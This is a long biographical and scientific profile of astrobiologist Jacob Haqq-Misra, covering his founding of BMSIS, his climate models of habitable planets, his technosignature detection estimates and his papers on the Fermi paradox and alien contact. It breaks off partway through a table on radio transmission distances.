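# Jacob Haqq-Misra: Career, Research and Public Views

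## Education, career and the Blue Marble Space Institute of Science

Jacob Haqq-Misra (born December 1984) is an American astrobiologist. Astrobiology is the study of life in the universe, including its origin, distribution and future, and much of his work concerns the future. He trained in meteorology and astrobiology at Penn State and helped found the Blue Marble Space Institute of Science (BMSIS), a nonprofit whose researchers mostly work remotely. He is now its director.

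He has published computer models of planets, which physics constrains fairly tightly, and arguments about how civilisations grow, make contact or collapse, which rest on a single known example. More recently he has built scenarios of Earth's next thousand years. Readers outside the field are more likely to know him for *Sovereign Mars*, a 2022 book arguing that Mars should be independent of Earth, or for articles asking scientists to treat UFOs as a serious research problem.

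The habitable zone is the range of distances from a star at which a planet can keep liquid water on its surface. In *Down to Earth With* (Thompson, 2014), Haqq-Misra described its limits as how far out a planet can be and still have liquid water, and how close in it can be before all the water goes away. He uses climate models to find these limits. These are computer programs that calculate a planet's temperature and atmosphere from physical laws.

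A planet in the habitable zone may still be lifeless, so astronomers also look for biosignatures, remotely detectable features that would indicate life. In *The Truth is Out There*, a profile in his old university's magazine, *Minnesota Alumni*, Haqq-Misra explained that one way is to pass the planet's light through a spectrometer, which works rather like a prism, and look for the pattern that each molecule, such as oxygen, leaves in the light. In SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, researchers look for technosignatures, remotely detectable features that would indicate technology, such as radio signals or industrial gases.

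The signs to look for depend on how civilisations develop, which is harder to predict from physics. A civilisation's technosphere is all of its technology and infrastructure, on its planet and in space. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed ranking civilisations by energy use, at the level of a planet (Type I), a star (Type II) or a galaxy (Type III). If civilisations tended to climb this Kardashev scale, some of them should be conspicuous by now. The galaxy is old and large, yet nobody has found a sign of another civilisation, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox after the physicist Enrico Fermi.

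### From Minnesota to Penn State

Haqq-Misra comes from Burnsville, Minnesota, and studied at the University of Minnesota. His first research experience there was in cosmology, with a group that flew telescopes on balloons to measure the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. He told Thompson that he was attracted to the philosophical side of the subject but found the experiments too slow, and he drifted towards theory and computation.

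In 2003, Jill Tarter, the SETI astronomer on whom the heroine of the film *Contact* is modelled, gave a talk at the university. Until then, Haqq-Misra had never heard the word "astrobiology" or realised there was "actual science going on underneath" the search for aliens. He took degrees in astrophysics and computer science in 2005 and went straight to Penn State, where he earned an M.S. in meteorology in 2007 and a Ph.D. in meteorology and astrobiology in 2010.

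Meteorology is relevant to astrobiology because whether a planet can support life depends largely on its atmosphere. Haqq-Misra trained in atmospheric dynamics, the physics of how air moves. NASA's *Jacob Haqq-Misra*, his entry in the records of the agency's astrobiology institute, lists projects starting in 2006 with work on the composition and climate of early atmospheres under James Kasting, a Penn State scientist who had done much to define the habitable zone. Later projects cover early Mars and the detection of biosignatures. His publications from these years include a paper with Kasting and the meteorologist Sukyoung Lee on how much oxygen and hydrogen peroxide Earth had before photosynthesis, and a co-authored study of volcanic sulphur on early Mars.

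His 200-page doctoral thesis, *A dynamical hierarchy for the general circulation*, presents a way to separate the general circulation, the large-scale movement of a planet's atmosphere, into its parts. In *Tropopause Structure and the Role of Eddies*, Haqq-Misra, Lee and Frierson (2011) applied this method, using a model described in the thesis, to investigate what sets the height of the tropopause. The tropopause is the boundary between the lower atmosphere, where weather happens, and the much drier stratosphere above it.

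They began with an artificial atmosphere that had no winds, so that radiation and convection alone fixed the temperature of each column of air. Next they let air overturn between the equator and higher latitudes. Finally they nudged the model so that eddies could form, the swirling disturbances that make up much of the weather outside the tropics. For any quantity *x*, such as temperature, the contribution of the eddies is then a subtraction:

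δ(*x*) = *x*(with eddies) − *x*(without eddies)

The team ran the whole sequence twice, once with moisture and once in a completely dry atmosphere. They gave each simulation 3,000 simulated days to settle, then analysed the next 1,000.

Haqq-Misra and colleagues concluded that eddies can produce a realistic tropopause profile on their own, largely by driving a slow circulation in the stratosphere. The high tropopause of the tropics is conventionally attributed to moist convection, the rising of warm, wet air. Their simulated dry atmosphere had no moist convection, but once eddies were present, its tropopause was nearly as high in the tropics as that of the moist atmosphere and dropped abruptly at about 30 degrees of latitude, much as the real one does. Moisture did raise the tropopause overall. The simulated planet had no land or seasons, and its water vapour did not affect radiation, so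 the results show that the mechanism can work but not how much of the real tropopause it accounts for.

Such simplified models would appeal to someone interested in other worlds, where observations are scarce and researchers must rely mostly on physics. By 2010 he was presenting work on what keeps an atmosphere stable on planets with one side always facing their star. Lee and Kasting both published with him in these years, but the papers do not show which of them, if either, supervised the thesis.

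After his doctorate, he was a postdoctoral researcher at the Rock Ethics Institute, also at Penn State. There he studied the science and ethics of geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of a planet's climate, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's short biography, *Dr. Jacob D. Haqq-Misra*. Much of his later writing also combines climate physics with ethics. His most recent degree is an M.B.A. from Southern New Hampshire University, which he received in 2021, after more than a decade of helping to run a nonprofit.

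### Founding and running the institute

The institute grew out of two separate plans. Sanjoy Som, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, wanted astronauts to wear a symbol of Earth instead of their national flags. He called the idea One Flag in Space. In *BMSIS Scientist Feature*, Sharma describes its emblem, the "Blue Marble", as a sign of international unity. The emblem's name comes from the photograph of the whole Earth that the Apollo 17 crew took in 1972.

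Haqq-Misra, meanwhile, was thinking of starting his own research institute. He later told Baum in an interview that the two men and a few others met in a dive bar in San Francisco's Chinatown during a conference and merged their ideas. Blue Marble Space became the parent nonprofit, with Som as founder and chief executive, and BMSIS became its research arm.

Haqq-Misra told Thompson that he co-founded the institute in 2009, but Minnesota Alumni gives the year as 2012. The earlier date is more reliable because it fits the institute's own chronology. Blue Marble Space went online on Earth Day, 22 April 2009, and both it and the institute celebrated their tenth year in 2019, according to BMSIS's *2020*, a look back at the anniversary. The alumni profile also misstates his doctorate in meteorology and astrobiology as one in meteorology and astronomy.

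His reasons for wanting an independent institute were mostly practical. He wanted to do research without the structural constraints of a university or government laboratory, and to control his own money and time. He particularly objected to overhead, the share of a grant that a university keeps for buildings and administration. To cover it, scientists have to ask funders for much more than the research itself costs. A hypothetical 50 per cent overhead charge, for example, would turn a $100,000 project into a $150,000 request. He told Thompson that BMSIS did not need to charge as much overhead as a university, and that he could do all of his work from a home office on an ordinary desktop workstation, without a supercomputer. That office was in central Pennsylvania in 2014 and is now in Delaware.

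His colleagues work in much the same way. BMSIS says its scientists collaborate through "virtual communication tools", and the addresses on its staff list, *People*, include Mountain View, Tokyo, Abu Dhabi and Kolkata. Many of the people listed also have posts at NASA centres or in university departments. For them the institute seems to be more a second affiliation than a main employer, which must help to keep its running costs low. The arrangement suits theorists best, because anyone who needs a laboratory has to find one at another institution.

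Working independently makes a scientist's income uncertain. In NASA's *Interview with Sanjoy Som from the Exobiology Branch*, Som described himself as a "soft money" scientist, meaning that his income depends on his grants. No single grant covered all his research time. One might pay for 10 per cent of it and another for 20 or 25, and he filled the gaps with project work at NASA's Ames Research Center and by running a programme for student researchers there. At the time of the interview, in 2019, Blue Marble Space was ten years old and still could not pay an executive a full salary. Five years earlier, Haqq-Misra had said that the organisation now had an income but that he and his colleagues were "still trying to get the ball rolling".

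Some of his research is unfunded. In the interview with Baum, he recalled a media controversy in which journalists assumed that the government had paid for their joint work, partly because a third colleague had misused a NASA affiliation. Since then, he has added a line to unfunded papers stating that "no funding was used for this research".

Besides its research, Blue Marble Space runs SAGANet, an online network for astrobiologists and the public, and the science-news site Sciworthy. It once had a shop in Pennsylvania that sold microgreens and worm castings.

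### Posts, collaborators and books

Haqq-Misra is director and a senior research investigator at BMSIS, and chief operating officer of Blue Marble Space. He belongs to the American Geophysical Union and the International Astronomical Union (IAU), and is a corresponding member of the International Academy of Astronautics. *Science in Philosophy, Philosophy in Science*, a profile by Ger from before *Sovereign Mars* came out, also lists him as a member of the academy's permanent SETI committee and of METI International's advisory council. METI, the practice of deliberately sending messages to possible extraterrestrial civilisations, is much more contentious than listening for them.

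Haqq-Misra met Seth Baum in 2008, when both were graduate students at Penn State. Their mutual friend Shawn Domagal-Goldman introduced them, and conversations among the three about what astrobiology implies for human civilisation led to several joint papers. Baum later co-founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank.

In 2020 and 2021, Haqq-Misra and Ravi Kopparapu, a planetary scientist at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, wrote articles for *Scientific American* and *The Washington Post* about UFOs, which officials now call unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP).

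Haqq-Misra's first known book, *Planetary Messenger*, is a work of fiction that he had self-published by 2014. It imagines that astronomers in the near future find a planet much like Earth, and follows how the discovery affects religion and society. He told Thompson that the book has a story but that the philosophy is the point. Ger quotes him as saying that he himself was raised a fundamentalist Christian and believed all of it for 27 years. He has since left the faith, but he has argued that scientists do the public a disservice when they ignore religion, given how many people believe in a higher power.

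*Sovereign Mars: Transforming Our Values through Space Settlement* followed in November 2022, published by the University Press of Kansas. Minnesota Alumni credits him with three books but names only that one, so one title remains unidentified. The magazine also mentions a volume he was then co-editing on why scientists should investigate UFOs, but it is unclear whether that volume has been published.

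### Symposium 404

In March 2026 he chaired the scientific committee for IAU Symposium 404, "Advancing the Search for Technosignatures". The IAU had received the letter of intent for the symposium in 2024, with Haqq-Misra as the contact. His proposed programme covered radio and optical signals, gases in the atmospheres of planets around other stars, megastructures, and traces of technology within the solar system.

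The meeting, which had much in common with his institute, ran entirely online from 2 to 6 March. The letter of intent lists no chair of a local organising committee. Registration cost $50 early and $60 later, according to BMSIS, and included an electronic copy of the proceedings from Cambridge University Press. The organisers scheduled a four-hour Atlantic session and a two-hour Pacific one, plus activities that people could follow in their own time.

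## Physical models of habitable planets and detectable technology

Climate models work by balancing energy. A planet absorbs starlight and gives off infrared radiation, and its temperature settles where the two are equal. For a planet with no greenhouse gases the balance is

*S*(1 − *α*)/4 = *σT*⁴

where *S* is the starlight reaching the planet, *α* is its albedo (the fraction of light it reflects), *T* is its temperature in kelvin and *σ* is a physical constant. The 4 is there because a sphere has four times the area of the disc that catches the light. Earth receives 1,361 watts per square metre and reflects about 30 per cent, which gives 255 K, or −18 °C. The real average is 288 K. Greenhouse gases make up the difference by absorbing infrared radiation on its way out, so a climate model has to calculate how much each gas absorbs at each wavelength and height.

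A one-dimensional model does this for a single column of air that represents the whole planet. It is fast, but it has no winds and no day or night side. It also handles clouds badly. *Stabilizing Cloud Feedback Dramatically Expands the Habitable Zone of Tidally Locked Planets* (2013) explains that even a column model with detailed cloud physics cannot predict how much of the sky clouds cover, where they form or how high they sit.

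A three-dimensional model, or general circulation model, divides the atmosphere into a grid and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between the cells, so the planet's rotation affects the result. Clouds are smaller than the cells, so modellers represent them with simplified rules. Because of the extra detail, a single run can take up to 35,000 processor-core hours, or about two weeks on a supercomputing cluster, according to *The Sparse Atmospheric MOdel Sampling Analysis (SAMOSA) intercomparison* (Haqq-Misra, Wolf and colleagues, 2022). The desktop workstation that Haqq-Misra praised in 2014 can run only the simpler models.

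### Methane and haze on the early Earth

During the Archean eon, 4 to 2.5 billion years ago, the Sun gave off only 75 to 80 per cent of its present light. With today's atmosphere, Earth would have frozen over, but there is ample evidence that it did not. Carbon dioxide probably caused most of the warming. Methane is the other main candidate, because microbes that produce it evolved early and there was almost no oxygen to destroy it.

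Kasting's group at Penn State published a methane greenhouse model in 2000 that mistakenly shifted methane's absorption slightly in wavelength. Haqq-Misra, then a doctoral student, led the 2008 paper that corrected the error. According to NASA's *2008 Annual Science Report*, the correction reduced the warming considerably. The team restored much of the lost warming by adding ethane, a greenhouse gas that forms from methane in sunlight, to the model. But methane can also form a hydrocarbon haze that cools the surface, so adding more methane warms the planet only up to a point. *Evolution and Observable Properties of Rocky Planet Atmospheres*, a recent review, cites the 2008 paper for this effect and puts the onset of haze at roughly one part methane to ten parts carbon dioxide.

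Kasting and Ji (2025), in *Atmospheric oxygen and methane on the early Earth*, cite the 2008 paper for a warming of 6 to 12 K at methane levels of 100 to 1,000 parts per million. The upper part of that range now looks doubtful, again because of absorption data. Updates to HITRAN, a standard database of how gases absorb light, showed that methane absorbs more sunlight than modellers had assumed. Sunlight absorbed high in the atmosphere does not reach the ground, so this absorption cools the surface. Byrne and Goldblatt (2015), in *Diminished greenhouse warming from Archean methane due to solar absorption lines*, found with a one-dimensional model that this cooling outweighs the greenhouse warming above about 1,000 parts per million of methane.

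In *3D climate simulations of the Archean*, Eager-Nash, Mayne and colleagues (2023) extended that work to three dimensions. They simulated an ocean-covered Earth of 2.7 billion years ago, with a 17-hour day and 81 per cent of today's sunlight, and varied the methane from none to 3,500 pascals, about 3.5 per cent of the air. Warming peaked at no more than 7 K, at a methane-to-carbon-dioxide ratio of about 0.1. At higher ratios the planet cooled, and more strongly than in one-dimensional models. Their simulations included no chemistry, and so no ethane or haze, which suggests that two separate effects limit methane's warming at about the same ratio. The two estimates are for slightly different atmospheres, since ethane might add a few degrees to the 2023 figure.

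Neither estimate settles how much methane there was. Kasting and Ji's group favours 100 to 1,000 parts per million, but other modellers get 1 to 50 for the period after photosynthesis began to make oxygen. *The Archean atmosphere*, another review, leaves open when the haze formed and whether it formed at all. Kasting and Ji accept that carbon dioxide alone could have kept the early Earth warm, but methane still interests them because the great glaciations came when oxygen was rising and methane should have been falling.

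### Planets that keep one face to their star

About three quarters of main-sequence stars are M dwarfs, which are small and cool. Their habitable zones are so close to the star that tides should force planets there to rotate once per orbit, with one side in permanent daylight.

Clouds can shield such a planet from starlight in a way that one-dimensional models miss. Air rises most strongly at the point directly under the star, where the light is strongest. If the planet turns slowly, the rising air keeps a thick bank of cloud there, which reflects much of the light. In the first simulations of this effect, planets stayed stable under almost twice the starlight that one-dimensional models allowed.

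Those simulations gave every planet a 60-day orbit. Kopparapu, Wolf and colleagues (2016), in *The inner edge of the habitable zone for synchronously rotating planets*, a team that included Haqq-Misra, pointed out that the orbit is not a free choice. Kepler's third law fixes it once the star and the amount of starlight are given:

*P* = (*L*/*F*)^(3/4) × *M*^(−1/2)

Here *P* is the orbital period in years, *L* and *M* are the star's luminosity and mass relative to the Sun, and *F* is the starlight the planet receives relative to Earth. The earlier work had put the inner edge for a star of 3,400 K at 1.63 times Earth's starlight. A planet there would orbit in 21.2 days if the star were rich in elements heavier than helium, but in 10.8 days if the star were poor in them, because such a star would be dimmer at the same temperature.

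The team ran both cases on an Earth-sized, ocean-covered planet with a nitrogen atmosphere. The 21-day planet was stable, with a mean temperature a little above freezing, and reflected 54 per cent of the starlight. The 10.8-day planet heated up until the simulation failed. Its faster rotation strengthened the high-altitude winds, which spread the cloud bank towards the night side and let starlight through. In a similar comparison for a 3,300 K star, a planet rotating every 9 days needed about 26 per cent less starlight than one rotating every 60 days to reach the same temperature.

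To find the inner edge, the team moved the planet closer to its star until the model no longer settled, and took the last stable run as the limit. But a model can also fail for numerical reasons, and this affected the results for stars above 3,700 K. The new edge for those stars was at up to 20 per cent more starlight than before, and Kopparapu and colleagues traced the difference to an improved numerical treatment of convection. They also estimated that planets at the edge around the hottest stars in the study, at 4,500 K, could lose as much water as Earth's oceans hold to space in under a billion years, so the practical limit there is probably farther out.

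In 2017 Kopparapu led an update of how the same climate model handled radiation, which moved the edge again. For a 3,400 K star, the limit went from 83 per cent more starlight than Earth receives to 39 per cent more. It fell by about a quarter, as large a change as the effect of rotation. Yang, Leconte and colleagues (2019), in *Simulations of Water Vapor and Clouds*, cite this among their reasons for running several three-dimensional models on identical planets. For an Earth-like planet of a Sun-like star, the models' average temperatures agreed to within 8 K, partly because modellers had tuned all of them to reproduce Earth. For a planet with one face always towards an M dwarf, they differed by 20 to 30 K. Clouds and the absorption of light by water vapour caused most of the differences, and *Inner Edge Habitable Zone Limits Around Main Sequence Stars* (2024) notes that many three-dimensional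 models still assume cloud droplets of uniform size.

The cloud mechanism is better supported than any particular boundary because it appeared in a range of model configurations and in a separate NASA model.

Haqq-Misra then organised his own comparison, SAMOSA, as part of CUISINES, a family of projects that test exoplanet models against one another. It starts from 460 runs of ExoPlaSim, a simplified three-dimensional model that runs in minutes, for a planet that rotates once every 15 days and orbits a 3,000 K star. Air pressure ranges from 0.1 to 10 times Earth's. Haqq-Misra and colleagues chose 16 cases spread evenly over this range and repeated them with a full model, ExoCAM.

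Where both models reached a stable climate, they generally agreed on its type, although in one icy case their average temperatures differed by 28 K. They agreed less at the hot end. ExoCAM became unstable in six of the 16 cases, with temperatures climbing steeply, but ExoPlaSim found three of those six to be merely warm, with averages between 266 and 280 K. ExoCAM's numerical methods may have caused some of the failures, because they handle thin, steamy air poorly. Still, anyone choosing telescope targets using only ExoPlaSim, the faster model, could pick planets that have no liquid water. The 2022 paper set out the protocol and invited other groups to join over the following two to three years.

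### Cycles of freezing and thawing

Planets near the outer edge of the habitable zone risk freezing. Volcanoes add carbon dioxide to the air, and the weathering of rock by rain removes it, faster when the planet is warm. This feedback stabilizes the temperature and should let planets far from their star build up thick, warming atmospheres. If volcanoes supply too little carbon dioxide, however, the planet freezes. Weathering on land then stops, and carbon dioxide accumulates until the ice melts. Weathering then resumes and the planet freezes again, in what modellers call a limit cycle.

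Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and colleagues (2016), in *Limit cycles can reduce the width of the habitable zone*, calculated where this should happen. Their model sits between the two kinds above: it divides the planet into 18 bands of latitude and lets heat spread between them. They took the radiation in each band from more than 50,000 runs of a column model. Carbon dioxide changes much more slowly than temperature, according to

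d(*p*CO₂)/d*τ* = *V* − *W* − *W*ₛₑₐ

where *V* is the supply from volcanoes, and *W* and *W*ₛₑₐ are the losses to weathering on land and on the sea floor.

The answer depends heavily on how much carbon dioxide volcanoes supply and how quickly weathering removes it. An earlier model by Menou assumed a volcanic supply of 0.83 trillion moles a year. The team argued for about 7.5 trillion, the best estimate for the modern Earth. They also argued that weathering responds to carbon dioxide in the soil, where plant roots raise it to perhaps 30 times the level in the air. A lifeless Earth would lack that boost, so its atmosphere would hold more carbon dioxide and be warmer.

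With those values, the cycles disappeared for every type of star. The team's calculations with global averages implied cycles at the distance of Mars, but using separate latitude bands again changed the result, and the planet could keep polar ice caps while staying thawed near the equator.

When they cut volcanic supply to a tenth of Earth's, the cycles returned for some stars. A planet orbiting a Sun-like star began to cycle at 77 per cent of Earth's sunlight, with warm spells of about 5 million years between frozen periods of about 60 million. Around hotter, bluer F stars, the cycles began at 107 per cent, and the warm spells lasted only about a million years. Planets orbiting the cooler K and M stars never cycled. The difference arises because ice reflects visible light well but infrared light poorly. With the paper's values, snow-covered ice would reflect about 70 per cent of an F star's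 light but only 53 per cent of an M dwarf's, so ice melts more easily on a planet orbiting a red star.

The main result, that earlier work had overestimated the problem, is therefore more optimistic than the title. The problem remains for planets with weak volcanic activity or a sea floor that takes up a lot of carbon dioxide. Microbes might survive tens of millions of frozen years in refuges, but land animals probably would not. Haqq-Misra and colleagues suggested that searches for complex life should concentrate on stars slightly cooler than the Sun, because planets around M dwarfs may lose their water while the star is young and bright.

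*A more comprehensive habitable zone for finding life on other planets* (2018) accepts that limit cycles may occur on some exoplanets but doubts that they occurred on Earth or on early Mars, where Haqq-Misra and his co-authors had proposed them in related work. The cycles also matter less to its argument, because a planet with weak volcanoes can keep only a little carbon dioxide in its atmosphere and so has to orbit closer to its star to stay warm, whether or not its climate cycles. Nobody has yet measured how much carbon dioxide an exoplanet's volcanoes supply.

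### The spectrum of an industrial planet

Once a model has calculated the temperature and the amount of each gas at every height, a second program can calculate the planet's spectrum. Adding an industrial gas deepens the absorption at particular wavelengths, and a model of the telescope's noise gives the hours of observing needed to detect that change. The programs that calculate spectra can also disagree, and *Modeling Atmospheric Lines By the Exoplanet Community (MALBEC) version 1.0* (2024) describes a comparison of them within CUISINES. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu have applied the method to several gases, and Haqq-Misra later used it on imagined future Earths.

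Nitrogen dioxide comes mainly from burning fuel. On Earth, human activity produces about three times as much as all other sources, which include lightning and living things. In 2021 Kopparapu, Haqq-Misra and others calculated that a 15-metre space telescope would need about 400 hours to detect Earth's present level of the gas on a cloudless planet orbiting a Sun-like star 10 parsecs (33 light-years) away. Clouds and aerosols would weaken the signal and could also imitate it. The telescope was the larger version of LUVOIR, a NASA concept. The 2020 decadal survey of American astronomy instead recommended a mirror of about 6 metres, which would collect about a sixth of the light.

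Even a clear detection of nitrogen dioxide would be ambiguous, because natural processes also produce some of the gas. Attributing it to industry would require finding more than natural sources could produce, and that limit is hard to set for a planet whose lightning and biology are unknown.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, are less ambiguous because they have almost no natural sources. *Searching for technosignatures in exoplanetary systems with current and future missions* (Haqq-Misra, Schwieterman and colleagues, 2022) summarises his team's calculation for two of them, CFC-11 and CFC-12, on TRAPPIST-1e, an Earth-sized planet orbiting an M dwarf about 40 light-years away. If the planet had the same levels of both gases as Earth has now, the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) could detect them in about 100 hours of observing the planet pass in front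 of its star. This assumes that the planet has a suitable atmosphere and that the instrument has a low noise floor, the level of error that more observing cannot reduce. However, a civilisation may not make CFCs for long. Humans began phasing them out within decades because they destroy ozone.

Farming could last much longer. Fertiliser and manure release ammonia and nitrous oxide, and in 2022 Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and others proposed treating the two gases together as a sign of agriculture on a planet that also has water, oxygen and carbon dioxide. Present-day levels would be difficult to detect, and the signal became strong only in hypothetical cases where farms fed 30 to 100 billion people. Microbes also produce both gases naturally, so the claim depends on their combination and amounts, and it is open to the same objection as nitrogen dioxide.

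Astronomers searching for biosignatures have already faced this difficulty. On Earth, dimethyl sulphide comes overwhelmingly from marine life, and astronomers have reported possible signs of it on the exoplanet K2-18b. In *The Search for Technosignatures*, Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) call it highly speculative to infer life from the gas, partly because chemists have suggested ways it could be made without life.

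### Which telescopes could search for what

The 2022 survey grew out of TechnoClimes, an online workshop that BMSIS ran with NASA sponsorship in August 2020, with 53 participants from 13 countries. The survey covers telescopes from the retired Kepler to concepts decades from launch, but leaves out radio, which already had dedicated searches. It collects earlier estimates and adds no new detection limits.

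| Signature | What a telescope would look for | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial gases | Absorption at particular wavelengths | JWST for a few favourable planets; later, giant ground telescopes and space telescopes that image planets directly |
| City lights | The glow of sodium street lamps on the night side | In 100 hours, the larger LUVOIR could detect cities covering 0.6% of Proxima Centauri b, about 12 times Earth's share |
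| Heat islands | Cities warmer than their surroundings | A telescope about 70 metres across; none exists |
| Solar panels and giant reflectors | Unusual colour or brightness in reflected starlight | Existing ground telescopes for nearby planets, with better prospects from larger ones |
| Laser beacons | Brief pulses that outshine the star at one wavelength | PANOSETI, a planned survey of the northern sky |

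All of these estimates give the chance of detecting a signal if it exists. Only observations can show how many planets have one, and Haqq-Misra and colleagues stress that searches that find nothing also count as evidence. If a fraction *f* of planetary systems had a detectable signal, the chance of searching *n* of them and finding nothing would be (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Either LUVOIR or HabEx, a rival concept, could detect a planet-wide city around 30 to 50 nearby stars. If one system in ten had such a city, 50 searches would all find nothing only about 0.5 per cent of the time, so that result would make such a frequency very unlikely, though it would not rule out one in a thousand.

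When the survey appeared, astronomers had made no significant search for industrial gases or artificial surfaces on exoplanets. The survey argues on practical grounds that looking for the gases would take almost no extra resources, because the spectra astronomers take to study an atmosphere or look for life would also contain the gases' signatures. Vidal and colleagues also favour adding such goals to missions that are already going ahead, and advise anyone planning a dedicated search to design it to produce useful science even if it finds no aliens.

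## Arguments about growth, contact, catastrophe and Mars

Astronomers have not yet found a technosignature. Whether that means no other civilisations exist depends on how civilisations behave, a question that Haqq-Misra began writing about with Baum in 2009.

### The sustainability solution

The classic argument that we are alone comes from Michael Hart, who in 1975 imagined colonists travelling at a tenth of the speed of light. Their colonies would send out colonists in turn, and the frontier would cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years. The galaxy's disc is about 10 billion years old, so Hart reasoned that if anyone else had existed, they would be here by now.

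Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, questioned the assumption about growth. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Hart assumed that civilisations keep growing exponentially, or nearly so, because humans spread across Earth that way.
2. On Earth, exponential growth in consumption cannot last, because the planet's mass is finite and sunlight arrives at a constant rate.
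3. If other civilisations face similar limits, they too must eventually slow down or collapse.
4. The absence of a galactic civilisation therefore counts only against civilisations that kept up fast growth. Slow growers may not have reached us, and fast growers may have come and gone.

They pointed out that human societies have done both. The !Kung San of the Kalahari are as intelligent as anyone else and did not expand exponentially. According to the account they cite, Easter Island's society used up its resources and lost much of its population.

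A calculation by Kardashev shows how quickly exponential growth gets out of hand. He put humanity's power use in 1964 at about 4 × 10¹² watts, which was his planetary level, and a star's output at about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, or 10¹⁴ times as much. At 1 per cent growth a year, the time needed to get from one to the other is

*t* = ln(10¹⁴) / ln(1.01) ≈ 3,240 years

which Kardashev rounded to 3,200. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) gives the average growth rate of the industrial era as about 2 per cent, and at that rate it would take only about 1,630 years.

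If growth continues at 1 per cent a year, the civilisation will need the output of a whole galaxy after about 5,800 years. In that time, light would cross only a small part of the Milky Way, which is roughly 100,000 light years across. So Haqq-Misra and Baum are right that exponential growth cannot continue on a galactic scale.

Hart's argument may not depend on exponential growth. His frontier moves outwards at a constant speed, so the volume behind it grows with the cube of time, which is far slower than exponential growth in the long run. A civilisation could use resources sustainably at every star it settled and still keep sending out ships. Sustainable expansion would explain the absence of extraterrestrials only if it were very slow or stopped altogether, and finite resources don't guarantee that.

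The explanation also has to cover every civilisation, since a single exception could fill the galaxy. Wright, Haqq-Misra and colleagues (2022) later argued in *The Case for Technosignatures* that this could happen easily. They cited simulations in which civilisations rarely launch ships, and the ships can reach only the nearest stars, yet the number of settlements still grows until suitable stars run out.

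Haqq-Misra and Baum do not reply directly to this objection in the 2009 paper. Their closest reply is that limits on growth would apply even to a civilisation that overcame every other barrier to expansion, and that fast growers would collapse too quickly, by astronomical standards, for us to be likely to see them. They concede that a civilisation could in principle fill the galaxy and then slow down in time to survive. They answer that this has probably not happened, since we see no such civilisation, but that absence is what they set out to explain.

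I therefore think the argument rebuts Hart's claim that an empty sky shows we are alone. But it explains the empty sky only if a limit applies to every civilisation, and there is no evidence of such a limit beyond Earth.

Haqq-Misra and Baum thought the silence made it somewhat more likely that humanity needs to adopt sustainable development to avoid collapse. They did not think it proved this, because the limits to growth might lie beyond a single planet. *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) draws the stronger conclusion that any viable alien community would tend to keep its economy steady or shrinking. Haqq-Misra and Baum allowed for slow growth and even some colonisation of space. They also recommended searching our own solar system for alien probes, which could be only 1 to 10 metres across and could have outlasted the civilisation that sent them.

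### What contact might bring

If slow-growing civilisations exist, we might eventually encounter one. In *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) catalogued possible outcomes of such an encounter. They counted any effect on humanity as contact, even detecting a signal.

They assumed that the aliens would almost certainly be more advanced than us. Humans have had radio for only about a century, so we are unlikely to meet anyone who has had it for less time. The outcome would then depend mostly on what the aliens wanted. They called a civilisation selfish if it valued only its own interests, and universalist if it valued something, such as life or happiness, equally wherever it occurred.

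In the beneficial cases, detection itself would answer an old philosophical question. Friendly aliens might also discuss mathematics with us or help with hunger and disease. Humanity might even defeat a hostile visitor and learn from its technology, though Haqq-Misra and his coauthors considered this unlikely.

In the neutral cases, the aliens are hiding, too far away or uninterested in talking. We might also decode their broadcasts and find them boring, or have to look after stranded aliens who become a mild nuisance.

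The harmful cases are the most numerous, but the authors warned that their number doesn't indicate how likely they are. Selfish aliens might eat, enslave or attack us. Universalists could harm us on principle, for example if they could support more lives with Earth's resources than we do. Others could harm us by accident, by bringing a disease or an invasive species, or by losing control of self-replicating probes or of an artificial intelligence whose goals took no account of humans. A message alone might carry something like a computer virus, or demoralise us by showing how far behind we are.

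Baum and colleagues drew some optimism from the sustainability solution. A civilisation that had survived long would probably have learned to manage its resources, so it would have less need of ours. But they also described a "maximally expansive" civilisation, which spreads as fast as it sustainably can and consumes whatever it finds. Such a civilisation is also a problem for the 2009 argument, because it would fill the galaxy sustainably.

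They advised keeping early messages to simple mathematics, since details of human biology could help someone design a weapon. They also advised humanity to avoid looking like a rapidly expanding civilisation, partly by limiting greenhouse gases, which aliens could detect in Earth's spectrum. They accepted that there are much better reasons to cut emissions. They assigned no probabilities, so the paper is useful as a checklist, but readers cannot use it to judge whether any precaution is worth taking.

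The greenhouse gas scenario made the paper famous. In it, universalist aliens notice the change in our atmosphere, conclude that we are a danger to other civilisations and destroy us before we can spread. Baum writes in *Media Page* that the publicity began when Haqq-Misra corrected a small typo in the online preprint, which moved it to the top of a list of recent papers. A *Guardian* journalist noticed it there and wrote about it on 18 August 2011. The subheading, which the journalist had not written, wrongly presented the paper as a NASA report, and other sites repeated the mistake within hours. Some complained that NASA was wasting public money.

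NASA denied any involvement in the paper, which the three friends had written in their spare time. Domagal-Goldman, then a postdoctoral researcher at the agency, had listed NASA Headquarters as his affiliation. International Business Times' *'Alien Invasion' Study not from NASA, Just Fun, Author Says* quotes his apology for a "horrible mistake". The attention lasted about a week and included an appearance by Baum on Fox News.

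Haqq-Misra later told Baum that disclosing the lack of a funder is just as important as disclosing a funder. He also recommended being open about affiliations and conflicts of interest, and answering journalists quickly.

### Whether to send messages

Haqq-Misra wrote his next paper on contact, *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space*, with Busch, Som and Baum (Haqq-Misra et al., 2012). They disclosed that Lone Signal, a company that transmitted messages from the public, had paid for the research and asked them to include its transmitter. The paper appeared in *Space Policy* in 2013.

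They began by asking whether METI makes Earth any easier to find, given how much radio we already leak. The distance at which a receiver can detect a transmission follows

*r* ∝ √(*PG*/*Bν*)

where *P* is the transmitter's power, *G* its gain (how tightly it focuses the beam), *B* the bandwidth and *ν* the frequency. A strong, narrow beam at a single frequency travels furthest. For an alien receiver with a collecting area of one square kilometre, the paper's estimates are:

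| Transmission | Detectable distance (light years) |
|---|---|
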